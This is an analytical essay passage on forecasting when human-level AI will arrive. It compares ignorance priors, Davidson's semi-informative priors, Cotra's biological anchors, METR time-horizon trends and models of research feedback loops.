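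To make the point, Caves picked six dogs that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, giving him odds of two to one, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that he didn't do bets, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead. Gott prefers larger samples. He reports in *Space Longevity* that of 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, about 95% left office within his 95% limits. Caves would expect that of any sample chosen without regard to age. This result doesn't show that the rule works for a single leader or field of research whose age is known.

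Still, Caves accepts the rule as the best bet for something with no identifiable time scale, provided that the forecaster starts from a prior of 1/*T*² and doesn't claim to derive it from the randomness of the present. Ord gives a more natural reason to start there, which doesn't depend on the present being a random moment. Suppose that each year of research has the same chance of success, that this chance is unknown, and that every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. Each failed year is evidence against the higher values. After *a* failed years, the chance of waiting more than *r* further years, averaged over the values that remain plausible, approaches *a*/(*a* + *r*) as *a* grows.

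This calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is doubtful for a growing field. Ord's mathematics also covers a rising chance. If the chance rises in proportion to the years since 1956, one squares the fraction, and the 2009 figures become an 86% chance of arrival by 2100 and a 0.25% chance of it taking more than 1,000 years. If the chance rises exponentially, the long tail of very late dates disappears.

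The forecast depends even more on the unit used to measure the search. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested applying Gott's argument to the people interested in AI timing rather than to years. If their number grows exponentially, a typical one lives near the end of the search, and there are even odds that the search ends within one doubling. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades to 2019, doubling every six or seven years. At that rate, a forecaster using this method in 2009 would have given even odds of human-level AI by about 2015.

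An early starting date has the opposite effect. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols, and if the search began then, the chance in 2009 of human-level AI by 2100 drops from 63% to 20%. (Few people were working on the problem in 1650, so counting those years in full is hard to justify.)

### Uncertainty in the exponent

Aaronson had in mind a narrower range of exponents, from about 3 to 4. A logarithmic prior with a lower and an upper limit is a proper distribution, so his objection that a uniform prior over all exponents doesn't exist doesn't apply to it. The probability it gives for human-level AI this century depends almost entirely on the limits.

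If the wait for human-level AI from 2009 is between 1 and 10,000 years, and probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of the wait, each of the four tenfold ranges has a 25% chance. The chance of waiting more than 1,000 years is therefore 25%. The base-10 logarithm of 91 is 1.96, so the chance of human-level AI within 91 years is 1.96/4, or 49%. If the lower limit is raised to 1,000 years, the uncertainty is still in the exponent, but the chance of human-level AI this century or in the next nine is zero.

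| What the forecaster assumes in 2009 | By 2100 | After more than 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant rule, search began in 1956 | 63% | 5% |
| Same rule, search began in 1650 | 20% | 26% |
| Search began in 1956, yearly chance rises in proportion to time | 86% | 0.25% |
| Even over exponents, 1 to 10,000 years | 49% | 25% |
| Even over exponents, 1,000 to 10,000 years | 0% | 100% |

Raising the upper limit lowers the chance of human-level AI by 2100 only slightly. With a limit of a million years, it is still 33%. To bring it below 5% this way, the forecaster would have to allow for waits of about 10³⁹ years, vastly longer than the age of the universe. "Thousands of years" is therefore a strong claim, because it rules out, or nearly rules out, the next ten centuries. Ignorance alone doesn't justify that. The justification would have to come from the difficulty of the problem, but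 Aaronson's arguments about difficulty didn't include a length of time.

This doesn't make 49% the right answer, because the result depends on the year in which the forecast begins. A forecaster who adopted the 1-to-10,000-year prior in 2009, and learned by 2026 only that AI had not arrived, would now give a 26% chance of arrival by 2100. A forecaster who first adopted the same prior in 2026, and measured the wait from then, would give 47%. Both claim to know nothing and have the same evidence, but they disagree because spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait gives the starting year a special role, and there is no reason to give that role to either 2009 or 2026.

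### Davidson's trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to give the ignorant forecaster a little common sense. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly note with the amount of effort that has gone into AI and confirmation that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

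He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. Laplace's rule is very nearly the *a*/(*a* + *r*) rule counted in whole trials, and it also gives young projects a high chance of early success. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, and rises to 99% if each trial is a month. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a correction for such problems.

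Davidson instead chooses the chance of success on the first trial by looking at comparable efforts. He lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields set out to achieve and did, in a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he also draws a more cautious estimate from it of a 25% chance of success within a century. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Inventions that transformed work as much as AGI might are so rare that he puts the yearly chance below 1 in 130. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

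A first-year chance of 1 in 300 has the same effect as adding 299 imaginary years of failure before 1956. By the end of 2020, the forecaster counts 363 years of failure, so the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%.

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. Years may be the wrong unit, since a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than one in which a few dozen do. In his second version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years of AI work so far. The field was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so more trials fit into each year. In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. This computing power was growing faster still, because computing was getting cheaper and laboratories were spending more on it. He assumes that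 the most expensive run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion.

| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined row also includes some probability that AGI is impossible, initially 10% in the central case. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a low of 5% and a high of 35%. These estimates imply much longer timelines than the scale-invariant rule does, and almost all the difference comes from the first-trial chance.

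Davidson found that decades of failure cannot by themselves justify putting the chance of human-level AI by 2036 much below 5%. To go lower, a forecaster must have believed before work on AI began that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. In this model, the long record of disappointment that skeptics often cite mainly lowers the forecasts of people who expected quick success, and has little effect on those of people who expected a long search.

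Davidson's framework can produce very long waits in two ways. One is to assume that research stops growing. If a trial is a 1% increase in total effort and the number of researchers levels off in 2100, each trial after that takes longer than the last. Starting from 1956, and with the number of researchers growing by 12.9% a year until 2100, the chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years is 34%, and the chance that it takes more than 10,000 is 32%. That leaves only a 2% chance that it arrives between those two points, which is roughly where Aaronson put his estimate. A forecaster who expects progress to stall in this way should predict AGI either fairly soon or perhaps never, and has little reason to single out the next few thousand years.

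The other way, which fits Aaronson's picture of AI as a million little keys, is to assume that several separate problems remain unsolved and that solving one gives no information about how hard the others are. Even with Laplace's optimistic rule, three such problems cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%, and five cut the chance by 2120 from 61% to 8%. But the assumption of independence is extreme. Under it, a forecaster who had seen 997 of 1,000 problems solved would learn nothing about the last three. Large language models have improved at translation, programming and mathematics together, which suggests that many of the problems are closely related.

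A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the method useless and objected that the "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that AI research is not a series of identical attempts, but replies that his results come from the inputs rather than the model of repeated trials. When he assumed that researchers must complete ten steps in order, success in the early years became far less likely, but after about 50 years the yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This is a good defense of the mathematics, but the results still depend entirely on the comparisons with other technologies, which he had already called weak.

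The larger limitation is that the method deliberately ignores what AI can do. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It did not arrive, so a forecaster who follows his method strictly must now be more doubtful than in 2021, despite AI's progress since then. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for such evidence. In 2021 a reader could reasonably have stayed close to them, but the omitted evidence now far outweighs what the model includes.

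### Whether to give a number

Aaronson had a more basic objection to turning ignorance into probabilities. A Bayesian expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Aaronson was willing to do this in limited domains, where he understood the possibilities and what it meant to have a prior, but not to extend this "local Bayesianism" into a "global Bayesianism" that covers every question. Everyone can list the possible outcomes with a deck of cards, but nobody can list all the possible routes to human-level AI, because some involve ideas that nobody has had yet. A year before the conversation, in *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson had explained that theoretical computer scientists learn to "hedge and equivocate" when asked how long a hard problem will take.

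Much of the mathematics above supports him. Starting from the same professed ignorance in the same year, a forecaster gets a 50% chance of human-level AI within 53 years by counting years from 1956, within 359 by counting from 1650, and within six or seven by counting papers. Mathematics can't determine which of these an ignorant person ought to count. Davidson's own work left him similarly distrustful of any prior whose main attraction is its simplicity or symmetry. He concluded that forecasters should base their priors on the record of comparable projects, while Aaronson concluded that they should be slow to assign probabilities at all.

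Yudkowsky conceded that the timing of AI is "very much a battle of the priors", which he called "unpleasant" for people who believe they should be able to exchange information until they agree. He said most of what they know about such a question is hard to put into words. Aaronson thought "unpleasant" was too mild, because he saw this as the fundamental problem for Bayesians.

The best reply to Aaronson is that people have to act whether or not they name a probability. Governments and students choosing a career will either prepare for human-level AI to arrive within 20 years or not, and either choice treats some dates as more likely than others. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that because very smart and well-informed people still disagree,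 most of us should spread our probability over a broad range of dates rather than hold a short or a long timeline. This advice rules out a forecast that gives human-level AI no chance of arriving this century, but it doesn't settle how broad the range should be or where its middle lies.

Aaronson's choice to work on other things is weaker evidence of an implicit probability than it might seem. One of his reasons was that a few capable people were already thinking about superhuman AI, so others had less need to. Someone who thought superhuman AI quite likely to arrive this century could sensibly make the same choice.

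His number was still useful because other people could check it against his other statements. Taken literally, a wait of 10³ to 10⁴ years rules out arrival in the next 20 years. But he had allowed that a few people in a basement might produce a superintelligence in that time, though he didn't expect it, so by his own account the chance was above zero.

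## Projecting computing power and measured ability

Other forecasters project the growth of something they can measure, usually computing power, though recent forecasts also use scores on tests of ability. They estimate what level human-level AI requires and when the trend will reach it. This is the main argument for human-level AI this century that doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development.

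### The brain as a hardware target

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the early 1970s, when his computer was far too slow to process stereo images as they arrived. His advisor, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls concluding that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do.

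His later estimate starts from the retina, whose function is unusually well understood. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that it detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had roughly matched Garry Kasparov with about a thirtieth of that power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. (The check is weak, since nobody had measured that share.)

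Moravec then projected when a cheap machine would match the brain. The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that pace, a $1,000 machine would match the brain in the 2020s. He chose a cheap machine because he didn't expect anyone to devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person.

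Ray Kurzweil used a higher target. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and projects that $1,000 will buy that much computing power around 2023. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, his famous date of 2045 is roughly when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his figure for all living human brains together. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it could converse well enough to be taken for a person.

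Moravec's computing-power target rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, and Kurzweil's was a hundred times higher than that. Yet if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the target moves the forecast date by less than seven years. Exponential growth makes these forecasts much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the target.

Projections based on computing power also assume that the right software will exist once the hardware does. In the mid-1980s Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations per second. By 2004, Moravec reports, Virginia Tech had passed that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about six million dollars, but nobody knew how to make them think.

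### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shifted the focus from running a human-level system to training one. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) using huge amounts of data, which takes far more computing than running the finished network. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term describes a model's effects rather than its abilities, but most readers have treated such a model as close to human-level AI.

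Her central method multiplies three quantities:

training operations = operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

She put the first at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The second, which she called the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. The third grows with the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

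Cotra's results imply very roughly 10¹⁴ data points. If each lasts 30 seconds, training at 10¹⁶ operations per second takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³¹ operations. If each lasts a working day, training takes about 3 × 10³⁴, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁷. The length of each data point, called the horizon, therefore changes the requirement by a factor of a million, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

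She added three more comparisons, or anchors. The table uses the medians and weights in Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Median operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Up to about 17 minutes per data point | 10³² | 35% together with long horizon |
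| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | About 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | About 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 35% together with short horizon |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

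Each anchor is a spread of values around its median. Cotra combined the six spreads in proportion to their weights to get the probability that any given amount of computing would be enough. She then estimated how much computing the richest project could afford each year. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the largest national economy.

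The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the mixture that falls within the computing power a project could afford by then. That chance came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The growth rate she underestimated

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review written six years later, finds that Cotra got the hardest things right. She expected AI to improve mainly through more computing power, which it did, and she was close on how fast spending would grow and prices would fall. But she badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which she had hardly studied. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, while data gathered since then suggest that their efficiency roughly tripled each year.

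She had based her figure mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. She slowed the rate further because she thought a broad ability would be harder to improve than a narrow one with a clear test. According to the same review, later research found that measured algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten depending on the task. That research found faster progress on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve, whereas matching the 2012 program had become easy.

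"Effective computing" combines the two trends by multiplying the raw number of operations by the gain in efficiency. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year in the 2020s. John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data in 2025, found that it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. The gap between the largest training run in 2020 and the middle of her anchors was about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would take 22 years to cross at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

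Crox was checking a model that Davidson published in 2023, which includes AI's effect on its own development and originally gave 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, it gives 2030. The review remarks that this matches the current mood, which is a reason for some caution, because people tend to check a model less carefully for errors once it gives the answer they expect.

Two early critics came close to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two growth rates, and noted that the rate for algorithms came from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, complained that Cotra had entered important rates as fixed numbers, which made the final distribution too narrow. He was right, since she had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

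The anchors remain mostly untested. Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run has grown 3.6 times a year since then, which is Crox's figure for raw computing, it is now around 10²⁷. At a threefold improvement each year, algorithms have become about 1,000 times more efficient since 2020, so such a run is equivalent to roughly 10³⁰ operations in the units of Cotra's table. That is a hundred times the median of the lifetime anchor, and nobody has trained a human-level AI, so that anchor was probably too low. If effective computing grows 10.7 times a year, it would pass the short-horizon median in late 2028, the medium-horizon one in 2031 and the long-horizon one in 2033. Reaching those levels would test her method, but whether the growth can last that long depends on budgets.

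### Redoing a billion years of evolution

Taken literally, Aaronson's argument from a billion years of evolution implies that researchers would have to repeat every operation that every nervous system has ever performed. The evolution anchor can be used to estimate how much computation that would take.

Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny roundworm. This adds up to about 10⁴¹ operations since the first neurons evolved. That is 14 orders of magnitude more than 10²⁷, or between 46 and 47 doublings.

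| Growth in the largest training run | Wait from late 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year, the recent rate | 25 years | About 2052 |
| Doubling every two years | 93 years | About 2120 |
| Doubling every 21.5 years | 1,000 years | About 3026 |

These dates assume no improvement in algorithms. They are also fairly robust. If the largest run today is ten times smaller than 10²⁷, the first date moves by less than two years and the second by less than seven. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, which would add seven years to the first and 27 to the second. On an exponential trend, even the computing power to replay a billion years of evolution literally would arrive in decades or about a century, rather than millennia.

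The trend could not continue that far. Prices that halve every two and a half years would fall by a factor of about 1,000 over 25 years, so the remaining factor of 10¹¹ would have to come from bigger budgets and longer training runs. If a run costs $1 billion today, that means spending around $10²⁰, roughly a million times the world economy's yearly output. Once spending reaches its ceiling, computing can grow only through falling prices and general economic growth, which on Cotra's assumptions would together double it every two years and a few months. The second row of the table is therefore more realistic, though it still requires prices to fall for 90 years.

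Energy is a harder limit. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would use 10²⁹ joules, or about a billion years of the world's present electricity consumption. Chips a million times more efficient would still use a thousand years' worth. The 10⁴¹ figure covers only the animals' nervous systems, and a simulation of evolution would also have to include their bodies and surroundings.

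Someone who believed that researchers must repeat all of evolution should therefore conclude that they may never reach human-level AI that way. For the wait to be a few thousand years, growth in computing power would have to slow to a doubling every few decades and then hold that rate for longer than modern science has existed.

But researchers don't have to repeat evolution. Training, unlike evolution, adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Language models also learn from text written by people, so they start from the work of brains that have already evolved. The models that now write software and prove theorems came from training runs about a hundred-trillionth the size of the evolution anchor, so these abilities, at least, didn't require repeating more than a tiny fraction of evolution's billion years of computation.

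### Hardware and discovery

Yudkowsky has never accepted projections of this kind, although they support his shorter timeline. In his 2009 conversation with Aaronson, he called AI "a question of software rather than hardware". Earlier, in the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote more bluntly that Moore's law would be no use at all for predicting when AI would arrive. The computing power that AI requires falls as researchers learn more about how to build it, and nobody can predict how fast it will fall. He later argued that comparing a computer with a brain doesn't help, because the two use computing so differently. Similarly, nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts or so that a brain uses.

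He disagreed with Cotra and predicted that some new method would invalidate the calculation. He argued that if the methods of 2020 would succeed only in the 2050s, people would find better ones before then.

Aaronson told Yudkowsky that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had "already stopped" in some respects and would stop very soon in others. Moravec had already answered earlier warnings of this kind. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometers across, engineers wrote that chips were near their limits. Major articles repeated the warning in 1996, when the details were approaching 0.1 micrometers. Progress sped up after the first warning because research laboratories already had solutions that the industry had not needed until then. This history is a good reason to discount the next warning,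 though one of them must eventually be right.

Neural networks made Aaronson's point matter less than he expected. Between 2010 and 2022, the computing used in the largest training runs grew about ten-billion-fold, according to Epoch AI. Doubling every two years would have multiplied it by 64. Most of the growth came from laboratories buying more chips, running them in parallel for longer, and using chips designed for the arithmetic in neural networks. The trend now depends on spending, which can't keep growing several times faster than the economy.

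The evidence for Yudkowsky's objection is mixed. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between the computing used to train a network and the errors it makes. These let a laboratory predict fairly well how much a larger training run will help. Hardware also seems to influence when software discoveries happen. Epoch AI notes that many designs behind the success of neural networks were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing to use them. Moravec had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale in programs for reading printed text. They relied on hand-built rules when computers ran at ten million instructions per second, and began to learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 million.

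*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the upheaval Yudkowsky expected has not happened, and that progress has been smooth enough to measure. It identifies two breaks in the trend. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and AI systems began to handle longer tasks around 2024, when laboratories found that models did better if they could compute for longer before answering. The review regards the second break as too small to count as a new paradigm. But it came from a software discovery that sped up progress and that no projection of training runs included, so Yudkowsky could fairly claim it as a modest example of what he expected.

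His objection is strongest on the target, because a scaling law predicts how many errors a network will make in guessing the next piece of text, but not how few errors amount to human-level AI. Chess shows how much the computing needed can depend on the method. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, whereas the programs of 1995 could not reach today's standard with any realistic amount. Converting better algorithms into an equivalent amount of hardware works reasonably well for small improvements but may not work at all for large ones.

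### Time horizons and capability scores

Measured ability avoids part of this problem, because a forecaster can track what AI systems do without knowing how much computing power it takes. Forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This length reflects the difficulty of the work, so a system with a 12-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person 12 hours.

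AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate programming. After METR released updated measurements, forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. They forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" level, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

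A simple extrapolation can start in September 2026 from Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which give it a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of about a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours, which is between 10 and 11 doublings from 70 minutes.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a working year | 80% horizon reaches a working year |
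|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 4.5 months | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2030 |
| 5.5 months | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 |

The choice of success rate changes the projected date by more than a year. The required task length matters less, because requiring three years, as Kokotajlo earlier did, adds only about six months at his doubling time. His own median is earlier than every date in the table, partly because his model, unlike a constant doubling time, accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

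All these dates lie outside the range of the measurements. To confirm a horizon of a year, METR would need tasks that take people a year and a reliable way to score them. The tasks would also have to be well defined from the start, but much year-long work isn't, and a large part of doing it well is deciding what the task should be.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score for each model by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen two to three points in the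 two months between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. It rose five, but a single jump is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

If the rate holds, the best model will score about 217 at the end of 2029. No score on the index corresponds to human-level AI, so we can't know whether a model scoring 217 would qualify. We can use the index to see when progress speeds up or slows down, but to forecast a date for human-level AI, we would first have to decide what score counts.

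A model can pass the human score on every available benchmark and still lack an ability that none of them covers. Developers build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to set and mark, and laboratories then work on whatever the benchmarks measure. Astra, for instance, scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath but showed poor judgment in Epoch AI's office trial. An average score can also keep rising while the weakest ability hardly improves, and most definitions of human-level AI depend on the weakest ability.

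A trend can also make human-level AI look further away than it is. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that human-level AI may not need a horizon of several years, because people split most long projects into pieces that take less than a year. Companies finish such projects even when employees leave halfway through and others take over from their notes. If AI systems can hand over work equally well, they could complete a ten-year project long before any of them has a ten-year horizon.

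## How feedback shortens the wait

If AI speeds up AI research, a goal that is centuries away at today's pace may be only decades away. Forecasters leave out this possibility when they assume that AI will keep improving at about its current rate.

### Four loops

Feedback can run through researchers' tools, through research that AI does itself, through chips, or through money.

The tool loop is the oldest. Engineers design each chip on computers that contain earlier chips, and programmers use software to write software, but people still decide what to try and judge the results. In the research loop, AI does both. It suggests a change to the training method, runs the experiment and builds a better model, which looks for the next change. In the chip loop, AI designs better chips or better ways of making them, and laboratories use those chips to train and run more AI. In the money loop, companies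 sell what AI can do and spend the revenue on more computing power.

These loops run at very different speeds. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines a loop's generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle. An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) in seconds. Finding a better way to train the underlying model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The fastest loop will probably stop producing gains first, because rewriting the scaffold leaves the underlying model unchanged.

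The slower loops may last longer. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that, once AI has taken over AI research, the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. The estimate is about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. Loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in an economy whose output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the loops outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where a quantity in the model becomes infinite.

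A feedback loop can also be too weak to matter. In the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing a loop's strength by giving people a large extra supply of what they produce and seeing how much faster they then produce more of it. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. He guessed that chips would then double in power every 17 months instead of every 18, because the engineers' own computers weren't what held them back. Then he supposed that the engineers were software running on Intel's chips. Chips six doublings better would make them think 64 times as fast, so progress would be 64 times as fast in calendar time.

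One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a ten-year-old computer. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together, at a negligible cost for a company its size, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception. Both were guessing, since neither worked at Intel.

### A goal 1,000 years away

Suppose that human-level AI needs 1,000 years of progress at today's pace, which is the low end of what Aaronson had in mind. If the pace doubles every *D* years, the progress made after *t* years, counted in years of work at today's pace, is

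(*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1).

If the rate of progress doubles every 20 years, the first 20 years produce 29 years' worth of progress at the starting rate, the next 20 produce 58, and the next 20 produce 115. The total reaches 1,000 years' worth after about 103 years. If the rate doubles every 10 years, it takes about 61 years.

If the pace of progress takes 20 years to double and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, every doubling period adds the same amount of progress, 29 years' worth at the starting pace. This is because the pace is twice as high for half the time. Reaching the goal takes about 35 doublings. The wait is just under 40 years, because 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on never adds up to more than 40.

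| Years of work left, at today's pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Pace doubles every 10 years | First doubling takes 20 years, each later one half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 43 | 30 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 103 | 61 | Just under 40 |
| 10,000 | 169 | 94 | Just under 40 |

Acceleration hardly changes the date of something ten years off, but it removes more than 98% of a 10,000-year wait. It therefore counts against Aaronson's forecast much more than it supports Yudkowsky's. Someone who forecasts "a few thousand years" has to believe that AI research will hold roughly the same pace or slow down for most of that time.

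The last column is unrealistic if taken literally. In the 1,000-year case, only about 150 years' worth of work is done by year 39, and the final doublings take a fraction of a second. But even if the acceleration stops early, the wait is still far shorter than 1,000 years. It is about 65 years if the pace levels off at 32 times today's, and about 41 if it levels off at 1,000 times. Forethought expects the acceleration to level off in roughly this way, because no loop's generation time can shrink to zero. It describes steady growth at human speed, then rising growth rates as machines take over the research, then steady growth at a much higher machine speed, and finally a plateau.

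All these figures assume that the acceleration starts now. If it starts only when half the work is done, the first 500 years pass at the current pace, so the total wait is more than 500 years however strong the feedback is. If it starts only when AI reaches human level, the wait is the full 1,000 years, and the feedback affects only the takeoff that follows.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

Most of the people who developed the idea were thinking about feedback after AI reaches human level. The statistician I. J. Good described it twice in the 1960s. In the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would follow at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" would cost a small percentage more. People could then educate it, teach it how it was built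 and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively.

Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also quotes Good's forecast that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The explosion gave Good no reason to expect that date, because it could begin only after people had built the first such machine.

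Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the idea into equations. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial together. Once there are as many artificial ones as human ones, the cost halves every two years, the same budget buys artificial scientists faster, and they cut the cost faster still. If *c* is the size of the whole community (1 at the start), *x* is the computing power a dollar buys (also 1 at the start) and *s* is yearly spending, then

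d*c*/d*t* = *s* · *x* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 · *c*.

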